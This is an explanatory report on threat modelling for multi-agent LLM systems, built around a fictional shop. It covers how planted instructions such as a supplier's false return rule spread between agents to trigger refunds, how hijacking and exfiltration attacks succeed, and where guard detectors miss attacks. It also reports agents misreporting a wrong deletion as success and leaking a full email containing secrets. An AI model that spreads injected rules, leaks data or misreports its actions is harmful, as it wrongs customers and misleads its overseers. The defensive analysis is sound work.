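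Interruption and loss are easy to confuse because both leave people unable to use the asset. The analyst can tell them apart by asking whether the asset would be intact if the cause went away. MedSite's staff expected to be almost helpless during an interruption of the patient database, but they could resume work when it came back. After a loss, they would have to check and re-enter everything since the last backup, which they thought would take all their time. A spare server can shorten an interruption, but it can't restore deleted data that nobody copied.

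An interruption can also cause a loss. If the shop's chat fails on the last day for returning a kettle, the customer may lose the right to a refund even though the chat works again the next morning. If a criminal encrypts the case record and demands a ransom, the shop may not know for days whether it will get the record back. In such cases the analyst should list both outcomes.

### How other lists divide the same events

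Security specialists more often speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are properties an asset should have. The four outcomes are events that violate those properties. Alberts and colleagues define integrity as an asset's authenticity, accuracy and completeness, and availability as when or how often it must be ready for use. Interruption and loss both violate availability, so an analyst who uses only the three properties may not notice which of the two a threat would cause. Losing part of a record also violates integrity, because the record is no longer complete.

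In their 1999 NIST guide on agents that travel between computers, Jansen and Karygiannis sort threats into disclosure of information, corruption of information and denial of service. They have no separate class for loss. They discuss the termination of a visiting agent by a platform under denial of service, but treat the deletion of a message as an attack on integrity.

The closest match to OCTAVE's four outcomes is in *Security architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT applications* (1991), a network security standard from the International Telecommunication Union, better known as *Recommendation X.800*. An annex, which is not formally part of the standard, lists five threats: destruction of information or other resources; corruption or modification of information; "theft, removal or loss" of information or other resources; disclosure of information; and interruption of services.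 The annex says that the threats to a system "include" these five, which leaves room for others.

Destruction and theft differ most for equipment. A fire destroys a server, but a burglar who steals it has both the server and any customer data on it. Alberts and colleagues also name destruction and loss separately when they define an outcome, but combine them in their threat trees.

*Threat Consequences* (Shirey, 2000), an extract from an internet security glossary, uses a different set of four: disclosure, deception, disruption and usurpation. Deception includes giving false data to someone entitled to true data. Usurpation includes taking control of a system's resources without authority, or making part of the system do something that harms security.

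| List | Disclosure | Modification | Interruption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three properties | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Availability, and integrity if part of a record goes |
| Jansen and Karygiannis | Disclosure | Corruption | Denial of service | No separate class |
| *Recommendation X.800* | Disclosure | Corruption or modification | Interruption | Two entries: destruction; theft, removal or loss |
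| Shirey | Disclosure | Deception or disruption, depending on the effect | Disruption | Disruption, if the system can't work without the asset |

Usurpation has no column because it can lead to any of the four outcomes, or arguably to none. A stranger who takes over the transaction agent has control that the shop never meant to give, even before using it.

### Seven kinds of failure among agents

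Yang and colleagues sort the consequences of attacks on multi-agent systems into seven families. They intend the families, like OCTAVE's four outcomes, to describe results rather than causes, so it is fair to test whether the four outcomes can cover the seven families.

A breach of confidentiality between principals is a disclosure, but the secret may be something few people would list as an asset. Researchers have inferred a system's topology, for example, and shown that several views that are harmless on their own can reveal protected information when combined. In the shop, the supplier might know that one kettle came back on Tuesday, and the parcel carrier might know which address it collected a parcel from that day. Together they could work out who returned the kettle.

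Interruption includes failures of availability or resource isolation, in which an attack through one part of a shared system degrades the service other principals receive. Yang and colleagues exclude ordinary slowness and found little systematic evidence of deliberate attacks of this kind.

Containment fails when an attacker's influence escapes the agent or context where it entered and keeps working elsewhere. If the supplier's instruction spreads from the policy agent to the other four, the analyst can record five memory modifications. But five entries wouldn't show that one event caused them all, or that the instruction could survive in the other agents after someone cleaned up the policy agent. Containment can also fail without false information. In an attack called CORBA, blocking behaviour spreads between agents, so the outcome is interruption.

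A failure of collective decision integrity changes a vote, a consensus or another group decision. "Modification" describes this reasonably well if the analyst lists the decision itself as an asset. The term does not fit if the analyst lists only the messages, because even truthful reports can lead a group to a false belief.

Attacks that redirect what agents are trying to achieve belong to the trajectory and goal integrity family. Suppose repeated pressure from other agents moves the supervisor from applying the shop's rules to keeping customers happy no matter what. Nobody has edited its written instructions, so the modified asset has to be the goal it pursues in practice. Yang and colleagues would count this as a security failure only if the shop had stated a protected goal and a limit that the change exceeded. A loss of accuracy alone wouldn't qualify. They also found less direct evidence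 for this family than for spreading attacks or manipulated decisions.

A transitive authorisation failure occurs when instructions or delegated permissions pass between principals and have effects beyond their original purpose. The kettle threat is an example, because the shop let the supplier describe products and the description ended up authorising a refund. An entry listing only "modification of a refund decision" would record the result but not the misuse of authority, and would look the same as an entry for a thief who edited the decision with a stolen password.

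Loss of independence is the hardest of the seven to place. It occurs when agents that should provide separate evidence come to depend on one another or on a common source. This can happen because the agents secretly coordinate, share a model or have read the same poisoned document. It may leave every record, message and service unchanged.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the supplier's false rule reaches the supervisor only in a message, and the transaction agent pays a £40 refund that the shop didn't owe. The accounts correctly record the £40 payment, earlier records are unchanged, nobody has learned a secret, and the service is running normally. OCTAVE-S sorts assets into information, systems, services and applications, and people, so money doesn't obviously fit. It is also awkward to call the event a modification, because the supervisor made only one decision and nobody altered it afterwards.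 A repeated payment order raises the same difficulty, so *Recommendation X.800* distinguishes replay, in which someone repeats a valid message to produce an unauthorised effect, from modification, in which someone changes the message's content.

Next, suppose the shop requires two agents to agree before it pays a large refund. Both read the same supplier's notes and vote yes. If the refund is justified, no customer or employee is harmed, but the shop still lacks the protection it expected because the second vote added nothing to the first. This is a standing vulnerability if the votes are linked because the shop gave both agents the same model and sources. If an attacker gets the agents to coordinate, that is an event that belongs on the list of threats, even before it leads to a wrong refund.

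Theft of computing time can also occur without any of the four outcomes. A customer might use the shop's chat to get free help with a programming job, for which the shop pays the model provider. The chat still serves everyone else, so there is no interruption unless the extra work slows it down. Similarly, Jansen and Karygiannis note that when an agent pays for processor time, an attacker who floods it with messages increases its bill as well as its workload. They classify this as denial of service, although the agent could pay the extra bill and continue to work.

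In the last case, nobody can establish who is responsible for an action. An agent approves a refund and later reports that it didn't, or several temporary agents share a login and the records can't show which one acted. Jansen and Karygiannis call such a denial repudiation and note that it can result from misunderstanding as well as dishonesty. A platform can't prevent an agent from denying what it did, but it can keep evidence to settle the dispute. Jansen and Karygiannis list accountability as a fourth security requirement beside confidentiality, integrity and availability, but none of their three classes of threat matches it. Shirey puts false denial under deception, and STRIDE, a widely used list of six threat categories, makes repudiation a separate category.

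### Adding assets instead of outcomes

A defender of the four outcomes can reply that these cases expose gaps in the list of assets. *Recommendation X.800* defines an asset as "anything of value", and Alberts and colleagues use a similar phrase, so nothing in the basic definition restricts the list to files and machines. If the shop adds what it stands to lose, each case has an outcome:

| Case | Asset to add | Outcome |
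|---|---|---|
| Refund the rules don't allow | The shop's money; each refund decision | Loss; modification |
| Agreement without independence | The second agent's separate check | Loss |
| Use of the chat for other work | The monthly budget for the model | Loss |
| Approval that nobody can trace | Proof of who approved each refund | Loss, or modification if someone falsifies it |

The refund decision fits only if "modification" includes producing a wrong decision as well as altering a right one. That extension is sensible because integrity already covers authenticity, and a forged approval is no more authentic than an altered one. Similarly, "loss" has to include proof of approval that never existed, since the shop has no proof to lose if the system never recorded who acted. The missing record is a vulnerability, and the threat is that someone will exploit it by denying that they gave an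 approval.

Authority is harder to fit into these four outcomes. An agent that grants another agent a new permission modifies authority in the ordinary sense. But in the kettle threat, the transaction agent has the same permission before and after the refund, and uses it for a purpose the shop never intended. Adding "permission to pay refunds" to the asset list doesn't help. The analyst has to write the limit into the asset, as in "permission to pay refunds that the shop's rules allow", and count any payment beyond that limit as a modification. "Usurpation" would describe the problem more directly.

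The reply works best for an analyst who already knows which assets to list. Someone who has never considered that two agents might stop being independent is unlikely to list their independence as an asset, and reading the word "loss" won't bring it to mind. A longer list of outcomes can prompt analysts to consider such possibilities.

An analyst can also make the four outcomes fit by definition. If the analyst can invent an asset after finding a harm, almost any harm counts as a modification of some asset, and the claim that the four outcomes cover everything becomes nearly meaningless. The shop can avoid this by listing its assets before it looks for threats, and by treating each asset it has to add later as evidence that the first list was incomplete.

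Naming the asset is still useful. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to state the protected property and check that the harmful consequence occurred before assigning an attack to a family. Writing "loss of the second agent's separate check" instead of "attack on the vote" makes that property explicit.

### How a benchmark sorts attackers' aims

A shorter classification appears in An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, a set of 1,356 test cases for attacks that start with one agent and spread to others. The cases use 28 attacks on six multi-agent systems. An and colleagues sort the attacks by what the attacker wants:

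- Hijacking makes the system do something other than what the user asked, such as sending a request to the attacker's web address.
- Disruption makes the system fail at its task, either by upsetting coordination or by spreading misleading information.
- Exfiltration makes the system reveal confidential information, such as a password-like key.

Exfiltration corresponds to disclosure. Disruption combines interruption with some kinds of modification, since an agent that refuses to answer and an agent that answers wrongly both fail at the task. Hijacking is closest to modification of a decision, but it also resembles usurpation, because the attacker gets the system to work for them. None of the three objectives covers loss, so a test of whether an attacker can make agents delete the only copy of a file would need a new heading or a place under one of the existing ones.

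The results show why it helps to report outcomes separately. One defence repeats the user's task to keep the agents from straying. An and colleagues tried it on MetaGPT, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, and measured how often attacks succeeded in programming tasks:

| Objective | No defence | Task repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 79% | 10% |
| Disruption | 80% | 0% |
| Exfiltration | 60% | 72% |

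The average of the three rates fell from 73% to 27%, so a single score would have made the defence look successful even though leaks became more common. An and colleagues explain that exfiltration attacks usually hide the harmful request inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task can strengthen the harmful request.

An and colleagues' own defence had the opposite weakness in another system, AgentVerse. After each step, it removes everything the task doesn't need. In programming tasks, successful hijacking fell from 50% to 12% and exfiltration from 62% to 9%, but disruption rose from 60% to 74%. A shop might accept that trade-off if it cared more about secrecy than about being able to keep taking orders.

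Which agent is most dangerous can also depend on the attacker's objective. In CAMEL running on GPT-4o, hijacking attacks did the most damage when the critic was malicious, while disruption attacks did the most damage when the agent that specifies the task was malicious. An analyst who treated hijacking and disruption as one outcome might protect only one of these agents.

The percentages are of limited use today, because An and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model, all far behind current models. They also judged attacks by the system's final response. An exfiltration attack might count as successful, for instance, if that response contained a planted test key, but information that leaked from one agent to another and went no further would not count.

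Disruption was harder to recognise automatically, so a language model judged 585 of the cases. In a sample of 50, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 98% of the time. The other 771 cases needed only a search for particular text. This suggests that narrow outcomes have a practical advantage, because people can more easily agree on whether a secret appeared in an answer than on whether a system failed at its task.

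Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found that 13 calculate an "attack success rate". The term refers to different events in different studies, so 60% in one may not be comparable to 60% in another. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what counts as a success and whether they count it per message, per agent or per run.

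### Choosing a list for the shop

A short list of outcomes saves work. With nine principals and ten assets, the shop's analyst has 360 combinations to consider under the four outcomes, but would have 630 under seven families. A new colleague can also learn four plain words in a few minutes. However, a short list groups together threats that need different remedies, such as the thief's edit and the supplier's false rule, which both count as "modification".

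One threat often belongs to several of the seven families. The kettle threat is both an authorisation failure and a failure of the supervisor's collective decision. If the false rule stays in the case record and affects later cases, it is a containment failure too. Yang and colleagues expect such overlaps and describe a chain in which spreading influence could lead to a changed goal, then a wrong group decision, misused authority and finally a leak. They assembled this chain from separate papers and know of no single study that demonstrates all of it. The overlaps make totals unreliable, since one analyst might count the kettle threat once and another three times.

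The shop can keep the four outcomes for its main list as long as it counts decisions, money, budgets, independent checks and proof of approval as assets. The analyst can then check the entries against the seven families and add a family's name where it would change the remedy. The kettle entry would read "the supplier, through the product notes, causes the modification of a refund decision and the loss of the shop's money (authorisation failure)". Whoever chooses the defences will know from the words in brackets to include a check on where a rule came from, which a lock on the stored records would not provide.

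## What does a full list look like for a small system?

The kettle entry is one line of a longer list, and the shop's system is small enough to work out the rest. The shop is fictional, so the list illustrates the method but isn't evidence about real systems.

In this list, the asset is whatever a channel carries: messages between agents, a customer's conversation, product notes, entries in the case record or refund orders. Each of the nine principals might cause any of the four outcomes on any of the twelve channels, so there are 9 × 12 × 4 = 432 combinations, or cells, before the analyst rules any out.

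A cell names the actor, the channel whose contents are harmed and the outcome. The supplier in the kettle threat starts with the product notes, but the harm is to a refund order, so the threat belongs in the cell "supplier, refund interface, modification". The full entry adds the path from the notes to the order. Cells leave out motive because an attack and a mistake need the same access. Including motive would double the grid to 864 cells.

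### Who can do what directly

The access table uses R for read, W for write, B for block and D for delete. Three rules settle the doubtful cases:

- Anyone who can write to a channel also gets an R, because they know what they wrote.
- Anyone who can write also gets a B, because they can stay silent or send so much that nothing else gets through.
- New entries in the case record can replace old ones, so anyone who can write there can also delete. The supplier can take down its own notes. Nobody can delete a message, a chat or a refund order after sending it.

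| Principal | Messages it sends | Messages it receives | Customer chat | Product notes | Case record | Refund interface | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | – | – | RWB | – | – | – | 3 |
| Customer-facing agent | RWB | R | RWB | – | RWBD | – | 11 |
| Database agent | RWB | R | – | – | RWBD | – | 8 |
| Policy agent | RWB | R | – | R | RWBD | – | 9 |
| Transaction agent | RWB | R | – | – | RWBD | RWB | 11 |
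| Supervisor | RWB on each of 4 | R on each of 4 | – | – | RWBD | – | 20 |
| Staff operator | – | – | – | – | RWBD | – | 4 |
| Model provider | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Supplier | – | – | – | RWBD | – | – | 4 |
| **Cells** | 24 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 24 | 3 | **70** |

Each letter marks one cell that survives the direct test. R stands for disclosure, W for modification, B for interruption and D for loss. The rows and the columns both add up to 70 cells, about 16% of the grid.

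The supervisor has the most cells because it is at the hub. The model provider has none because the shop gave it no permissions. Some of the remaining cells are harmless. For instance, the supplier's R means only that the supplier could tell other people what is in its own notes.

### Adding indirect reach

The indirect test assumes that any of the five agents might act on anything it reads and pass on any information it has. The customer starts with three cells, all in the chat. In the first pass, the customer gains the customer-facing agent's abilities, including writing to the case record. All the other agents read that record, so in the second pass the customer gains their abilities too.

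The customer ends with 35 cells, which cover reading all twelve channels, writing to and blocking eleven of them, and deleting from the case record. The five agents and the staff operator also end with 35 each, because they all start with access to the record. The analyst gives the same 35 to the model provider, which can read or change anything that passes through its model. None of these eight principals can write to the product notes.

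The supplier ends up with 27 entries. It gains the agents' power to write, block and delete, and keeps its own power over the notes. But it learns nothing new, because it doesn't read anything the agents write.

| Outcome | All cells | Direct test | With indirect reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 108 | 27 | 97 |
| Modification | 108 | 18 | 100 |
| Interruption | 108 | 18 | 100 |
| Loss | 108 | 7 | 10 |
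| **Total** | **432** | **70** | **307** |

The totals by principal match the table, since 8 × 35 + 27 = 307. The direct count also matches the access table, which contains 27 Rs, 18 Ws, 18 Bs and 7 Ds.

The test rules out 125 cells, and 98 of them are losses, because few channels allow deletion. The other outcomes remain possible almost everywhere. The remaining 307 cells are the worst case rather than a count of likely threats, and the total is more useful for comparing designs. If the shop stopped the product notes from influencing the policy agent at all, the supplier would fall back from 27 cells to 4, and the total would drop to 284.

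The disclosure column covers only what the actor itself could learn. If the supplier gets an agent to leak one customer's address to another customer, the analyst records this as a modification of the chat and mentions the leak in the description.

### Ten threats written out

An analyst doesn't have to write 307 separate entries, because some threats are negligible. In the MedSite example by Alberts and colleagues, the hospital's team recorded just one threat for its computer contractor, which was not getting qualified support in time. The shop's analyst can also merge cells that share a path and a remedy. These ten entries include at least two for each outcome:

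| Actor | Motive | Channel harmed | Outcome | Path | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Deliberate | Refund interface | Modification | A false return period passes from the product notes through the policy agent, case record, database agent, supervisor and transaction agent | The refund interface calculates each deadline itself |
| Transaction agent | Accidental | Its messages to the supervisor | Modification | It reports that a successful payment failed, so the supervisor orders another | The payment software rejects a second refund for the same return |
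| Thief with the staff operator's password | Deliberate | Case record | Modification | The thief logs in and marks a kettle as returned | A second login step |
| Customer | Deliberate | Case record | Disclosure | The customer asks in the chat for "the full file", and the customer-facing agent includes someone else's entry | Software lets the agent open only that customer's entries |
| Database agent | Accidental | Its messages to the supervisor | Disclosure | It includes a gift recipient's address, which the supervisor passes on and the customer-facing agent repeats in the chat | Software removes every field the supervisor didn't request |
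| Model provider | Deliberate | Case record | Disclosure | One of its employees reads text that the agents send to the model | The shop runs a model on its own machines |
| Supervisor | Accidental | Its messages to the policy agent | Interruption | The two agents keep returning a case to each other while other cases wait | After five exchanges, the case goes to the staff operator |
| Model provider | Accidental | Customer chat | Interruption | Its computers fail and all five agents stop | The shop keeps a second provider ready |
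| Policy agent | Accidental | Case record | Loss | It saves a note over the only copy of a proof of posting | The record refuses a save if the entry has changed since the agent read it |
| Database agent | Accidental | Case record | Loss | The staff operator asks it to delete a duplicate, and it deletes the wrong entry | The record keeps deleted entries for a month |

The direct test alone would have missed four of these: the supplier's, the customer's and both of the model provider's. The thief isn't a principal, and the thief's threats go in the staff operator's cells.

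The supplier's path is longer than in the earlier kettle example. The policy agent copies the false return period into the case record. When the supervisor asks about the order, the database agent finds the period there and reports it with the purchase date. A check on the policy agent's own reports would miss this route. The route might also make the claim more convincing, because Li and colleagues found that agents treated the database agent's reports as facts but were more sceptical of what came from the customer-facing agent. In one case, the researchers rewrote the database agent's message and the decision changed from "deny" to "approve". They used fairly small open models, so a supervisor running on a stronger model might question the report.

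The customer gets the secret by asking for the whole document that contains it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat and control of their own computers. One agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in its owner's email, but when the stranger asked for the full email, the agent sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to recognise a sensitive request. Software that limits which entries the agent can open works however the customer words the question.

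Accidental disclosure seems to be common. In 2,485 runs without an attacker, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents included details the task didn't require in their messages to each other in 69.3% of runs, and in their final answers in 26.6%. In a smaller test, also without attackers, such details appeared in messages between agents in 28–35% of runs, depending on the framework. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the larger set to attacks, but attacks can't explain it if the 69.3% covers only runs without attackers. The true rate is therefore uncertain, even for the older models they tested.

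In their tests of defences, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, while leaks inside the system stayed at 31%. Similarly, a filter on the shop's chat might keep the gift recipient's address from the customer, but the supervisor and the model provider would still receive it. The entry therefore puts the filter on the database agent's outgoing message.

The evidence for accidental loops is weaker. Shapira and colleagues first thought that two of their agents had fallen into one, then discovered that a person had been prompting them every few messages. When they told two agents to keep answering each other, the exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens (pieces of words). Such a loop would keep a shop's customers waiting only if the supervisor handled one case at a time, which is worth checking before paying for a remedy.

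*X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of attacks on personal agents, describes a case similar to the mistaken deletion. An agent that was supposed to delete one comment permanently deleted an unrelated one from a live system, then reported that it had done what the user asked. The shop therefore can't rely on the database agent to report its own mistake, and needs a way to restore the entry.

Six of the ten threats involve the case record. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes controls on who can retrieve a stored entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it spreads. Limiting retrieval would help with the customer's request, and recording where entries came from would help with the supplier's false return period, but neither would stop the model provider from reading what the agents send it.

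MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, another published list, is organised differently. It covers three agents that review software, set up the computers it runs on and release it. It describes eight threats, rates the severity and likelihood of each, and lists 32 controls, 20 of which it marks as not implemented. The shop would do well to add a column showing whether each control is implemented, so that a manager can see how much work remains. But the example lists only its "top threats", so a reviewer can't tell which combinations the analyst considered and ruled out. A reviewer can challenge any of the 125 excluded cells in the shop's grid.

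### A scenario with two cells

When the policy agent saves its note over the proof of posting, it modifies the case record and loses the proof, so both cells describe the event correctly.

This kind of overwriting happens easily. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at the same time, and later saves silently erased earlier ones in all 20 trials. Checking for changes before each save prevents this. Khan's software and two ordinary databases rejected 427,308 conflicting saves, and none of the three allowed a silent overwrite.

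But keeping everyone's work can introduce contradictions. When agents wrote a text together, all of the texts contradicted themselves if the software kept every contribution, and about 86% did if later saves replaced earlier ones. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes scoring two conflicting claims and keeping both if the scores are close. In the shop, the staff operator could then decide between them.

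The analyst lists the threat once, under loss, because the shop would need another copy of the proof to recover. The entry also names the modification cell, so a reviewer can see that the analyst has covered both outcomes.

Sometimes the analyst can decide between two outcomes by naming the asset precisely. An agent in Shapira and colleagues' study tried to protect a secret by wiping its own email setup. The messages survived on the email company's server, but the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The incident was an interruption if the asset is the messages and a loss if the asset is the setup.

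### A scenario with no cell

Suppose the staff operator asks the database agent to correct a wrong purchase date wherever it appears in the case record. The database agent lists the three entries that contain it. The policy agent then copies the wrong date into a new entry about the return deadline before the database agent makes the corrections. The database agent corrects only the three entries on its list, so the new entry stays wrong.

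All the dates would have been right if either agent had finished before the other started. Every cell lists one principal as the source of harm, but this harm comes from the timing of two agents that each did their job. An analyst could record it as an accidental modification by the policy agent. The shop might then try to make that agent more accurate, even though it copied the date correctly.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the same pattern on a live group of computers. One agent was replacing a faulty version of some software. After it had listed what needed repair, another agent copied the faulty version into a trial release. Both agents reported success, but the trial release kept the fault. On ten sets of tasks that brought agents into conflict, uncoordinated agents produced a correct result in 13% of trials.

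Giving each agent its own entries wouldn't prevent this, because the two agents in the example never write to the same one. Making the agents take turns would, but that is slow. Lyu and colleagues' system notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets it redo the affected steps. The system also registers in advance how to undo each action. The results were within 5% of those from taking turns, and the agents finished 1.4 times as fast. The method depends on the agent judging correctly whether a change matters, which one inexpensive model failed to do in 5% of trials.

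The analyst records the scenario in a separate section below the grid, with "timing of the database and policy agents" as the actor, "case record" as the channel and "modification" as the outcome. A fire that destroys the case record also belongs there, because the grid lists only principals.

### Adding a sixth agent

Suppose the shop adds an agent that tells the supplier about faulty products. It exchanges messages with the supervisor, uses the case record as the other agents do, and writes fault reports that the supplier reads. The shop now has ten principals and fifteen channels, so the grid grows to 10 × 15 × 4 = 600 cells.

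Of these, 168 are new. Pairing the new agent with the twelve old channels adds 48, and pairing all ten principals with the three new channels adds the other 120. The direct count rises from 70 to 86.

Eleven old answers also change, so checking only the new cells would miss them. The supplier now reads what an agent writes, so under the worst-case assumption it can cause disclosure from all twelve old channels. Before, it could do so only from its own notes. With indirect reach included, 443 of the 600 cells remain.

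Cells already on the list may have new paths. A customer could falsely report a fault, and the new agent might write "known defect" in the case record. The supervisor might then approve a late return. This path falls under the cell "customer, refund interface, modification", but a remedy aimed at the old path, such as checking with the parcel carrier, wouldn't stop it.

The analyst should therefore rerun both tests on the whole grid, which software can do almost instantly, and compare the results with the old ones. The analyst then rereads every entry that involves the supervisor or the case record, since the new agent connects to both. Nine of the ten entries above do, all except the provider's outage. Li and colleagues likewise advise operators to update their ranking of channels after changing a component.

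Removing the new agent's access to the case record wouldn't restore the eleven old answers, because the supervisor could still tell it anything. The shop could instead have an ordinary program send the supplier a product number and a fault code from a fixed list. The supplier would learn that a kettle had failed, but not whose it was.

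## Do some channels matter more than others?

The shop's grid leaves 307 possible threats, too many for a small team to deal with at once. OCTAVE Allegro ranks threats by a score for their effect on the business. A wrong refund costs the same wherever the false information entered, so the shop also needs a way to decide which channels to protect first.

A channel's criticality is how bad the result would be if harmful content crossed it. Its exposure to a given actor is whether that actor can get harmful content into it. The supervisor's orders to the transaction agent move money, so that channel is highly critical, but a customer can influence it only through other agents. The customer chat is open to anyone, but the shop can check much of what a customer says against its records. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws, makes a similar distinction.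 Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that the system calculates separate scores for a flaw's impact and for how easily someone can exploit it.

### Corrupting one channel at a time

In *MESA*, first posted in June 2026, Li and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured criticality by experiment. They ran each task normally, then ran it again while a language model replaced the messages on one channel with relevant but false information. The other agents carried on as usual and could ignore the falsehood, reword it or pass it on.

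A channel's attack success rate is the share of tasks solved correctly in the clean run that the system gets wrong when that channel is corrupted. This rate attributes all the damage to the channel where the falsehood entered. In the kettle threat, that would be the policy agent's channel to the supervisor, even though the money leaves through the refund interface.

They tested eight topologies and three kinds of task:

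| Setting | Tasks | What the agents know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 20 refund, exchange and warranty cases | Each role sees only its own records |
| Software engineering | 50 short programming problems | Every role sees the full specification |
| Debate | 75 maths and common-sense questions | Identical agents all see the question |

The study used about 240,000 runs, including clean runs and tests of defences. Its five models can all be downloaded by anyone, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, and the weakest solved only 40–75% of the customer-service tasks even without an attack. In that model's worst topology, this left eight tasks on which an attack could succeed.

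In customer service, the most critical 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks, compared with 20% if all channels had mattered equally.

### Predicting criticality without an attack

Attacking every channel in turn takes many runs, so Li and colleagues devised a way to score channels without attacking them. Six of the score's eight features come from the message graph, such as whether a channel is the only link between two parts of the system. The other two measure how much the system's performance on harmless tasks changes when the channel is removed and when the content of its messages is hidden.

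For each feature, the channels in a system receive a rank on a common scale, with higher ranks for features that suggest greater criticality. The score of channel *e* is the plain average of its eight ranks:

score(*e*) = (*r*<sub>1</sub>(*e*) + *r*<sub>2</sub>(*e*) + … + *r*<sub>8</sub>(*e*)) / 8

Suppose the shop switched off the policy agent's channel to the supervisor and a quarter of its test returns came out wrong, but switching off the database agent's channel changed only a few. The shop would then rank the policy agent's channel higher on that feature, without having to write an attack.

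Li and colleagues started with eleven features and dropped three. One mostly reflected how many other sources the receiver had, and the other two didn't reliably improve the ranking. They also tried learning the weights from attack results, but these did slightly worse than equal weights on new topologies and models.

To test the score, they calculated it on half of the customer-service tasks and compared it with attacks on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives the share of successful attacks that entered through the chosen channels:

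| Channels chosen | By full score | By graph features only | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.9% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 24.9% | 22.0% |

Choosing the top 10% from the attack results themselves would have covered 39.6%, so the score came fairly close. The graph features alone did little better than chance, so an analyst who has only a diagram of the system can't expect to find the critical channels this way and needs to run some ordinary tasks.

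The five topologies in this comparison have only 4 to 14 channels, so 10% usually means a single channel. That would explain why a random 10% covered 15.5% of the attacks. For the shop's eight message channels, the score would mainly help to choose which one or two to watch first.

The scores still correlated with attack success when Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. The correlation was 0.71 with one model and 0.86 with another. In random networks of seven agents, where messages had many alternative routes, the average correlation was only 0.19.

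### Why divided information makes the difference

In customer service, the average attack success rate ranged from about 35% in a chain to 10% in a full mesh. In debate, it averaged about 7%. In software engineering, channels chosen by score covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than channels chosen at random.

Li and colleagues attribute these differences to what the agents know. In customer service, each agent holds facts that the others need. If only the policy agent knows the return rules and its report is false, the supervisor has nothing to check it against. Agents in a debate all have the original question, and programming agents all have the specification, so they can notice a false message and correct it. In a mesh, correct information can also reach the deciding agent by more routes.

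Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found similar results in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. They delayed, dropped, shortened or falsified messages in three kinds of system. Two of these had only one route for the evidence behind a decision, and they succeeded in about 3% of the disrupted runs. The third also sent the evidence directly to the agent making the decision, and it succeeded in 53%. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because some tasks counted a correct answer as a failure if its evidence had not arrived.

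The second route helped only if it avoided the fault. When the fault occurred before the routes separated, the second route improved success by less than 0.7 percentage points. The shop could make this mistake by having the policy agent save its report in the case record as a "second source". A false rule from the supplier would then appear in both places. For protection, the supervisor would need to get the rule from somewhere the supplier can't write to.

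Extra channels can also spread errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reports that adding links increased the number of agents that picked up an error directly. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least in rings and further in full meshes and networks with large hubs. Li and colleagues, however, found rings among the more vulnerable designs.

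The studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues recorded whether the final result was wrong, not how many agents had accepted a false claim before then. A false claim can reach every agent in a mesh and still be rejected because the agents have better evidence. Results also vary by task. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that an earlier study, NetSafe, found that chains resisted an attacker better on factual questions and full meshes did better on mathematics. The customer-service results are therefore a poor reason to turn every system into a mesh.

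### Which critical channels can an attacker reach?

Li and colleagues grouped channels by what an attacker would need to influence the sender. An attacker can influence the customer-facing agent through the text they enter as a user. They need write access to user-controlled records to influence the database agent, and write access to curated documents to influence the policy agent. To influence the supervisor or the transaction agent, they have to compromise an agent or intercept its messages.

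Attacks through the channels that were hardest to reach often did the most damage. Attacks on internal channels succeeded about 70% of the time in the ring, compared with 5–18% for attacks through the customer-facing and database agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) also found that an error did more harm when it started with a manager or supervisor than with a worker. In LangGraph, errors that started at the hub always made the whole system fail.

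In another test, the attacker could use only reachable channels, and Li and colleagues protected the ones with the highest scores. The attack success rate in the hub fell from 16.3% to 10.4%. It barely changed in the ring and the mesh, where it was already about 4%.

The shop can't simply copy these groups, because its supplier writes the notes that the policy agent reads. An outsider can therefore reach a channel that Li and colleagues considered fairly well protected. The analyst can find each channel's exposure from the shop's own access table and the indirect test. Ignoring the internal channels altogether would be unwise, because a thief with the operator's password could reach them through the case record.

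### Guarding the top channels

Finding a critical channel doesn't stop an attack on it, so Li and colleagues added a detector that compared each message's claims with the receiver's evidence from other sources. If the detector flagged a message, the system replaced the text with a neutral placeholder and continued from there.

| Channels guarded | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
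| 20%, by score | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| 20%, at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding a fifth of the channels prevented nearly as many attacks as guarding all of them, and required less than a quarter of the checks. It is uncertain how much better this selection is than a random one, because the results come from only ten combinations of model and topology and the margins of error overlap. *AgentSoV* (2026) notes that there is not yet a dedicated benchmark for placing monitors on a limited budget, so there is little to compare these figures with.

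The detector was weak even when it ran on every channel, missing about two-thirds of the attacks and flagging about 14% of harmless messages. One reason may be that it relied on the receiver's other evidence, and the most critical channels tend to carry facts the receiver can't get elsewhere.

### A ranking also helps attackers

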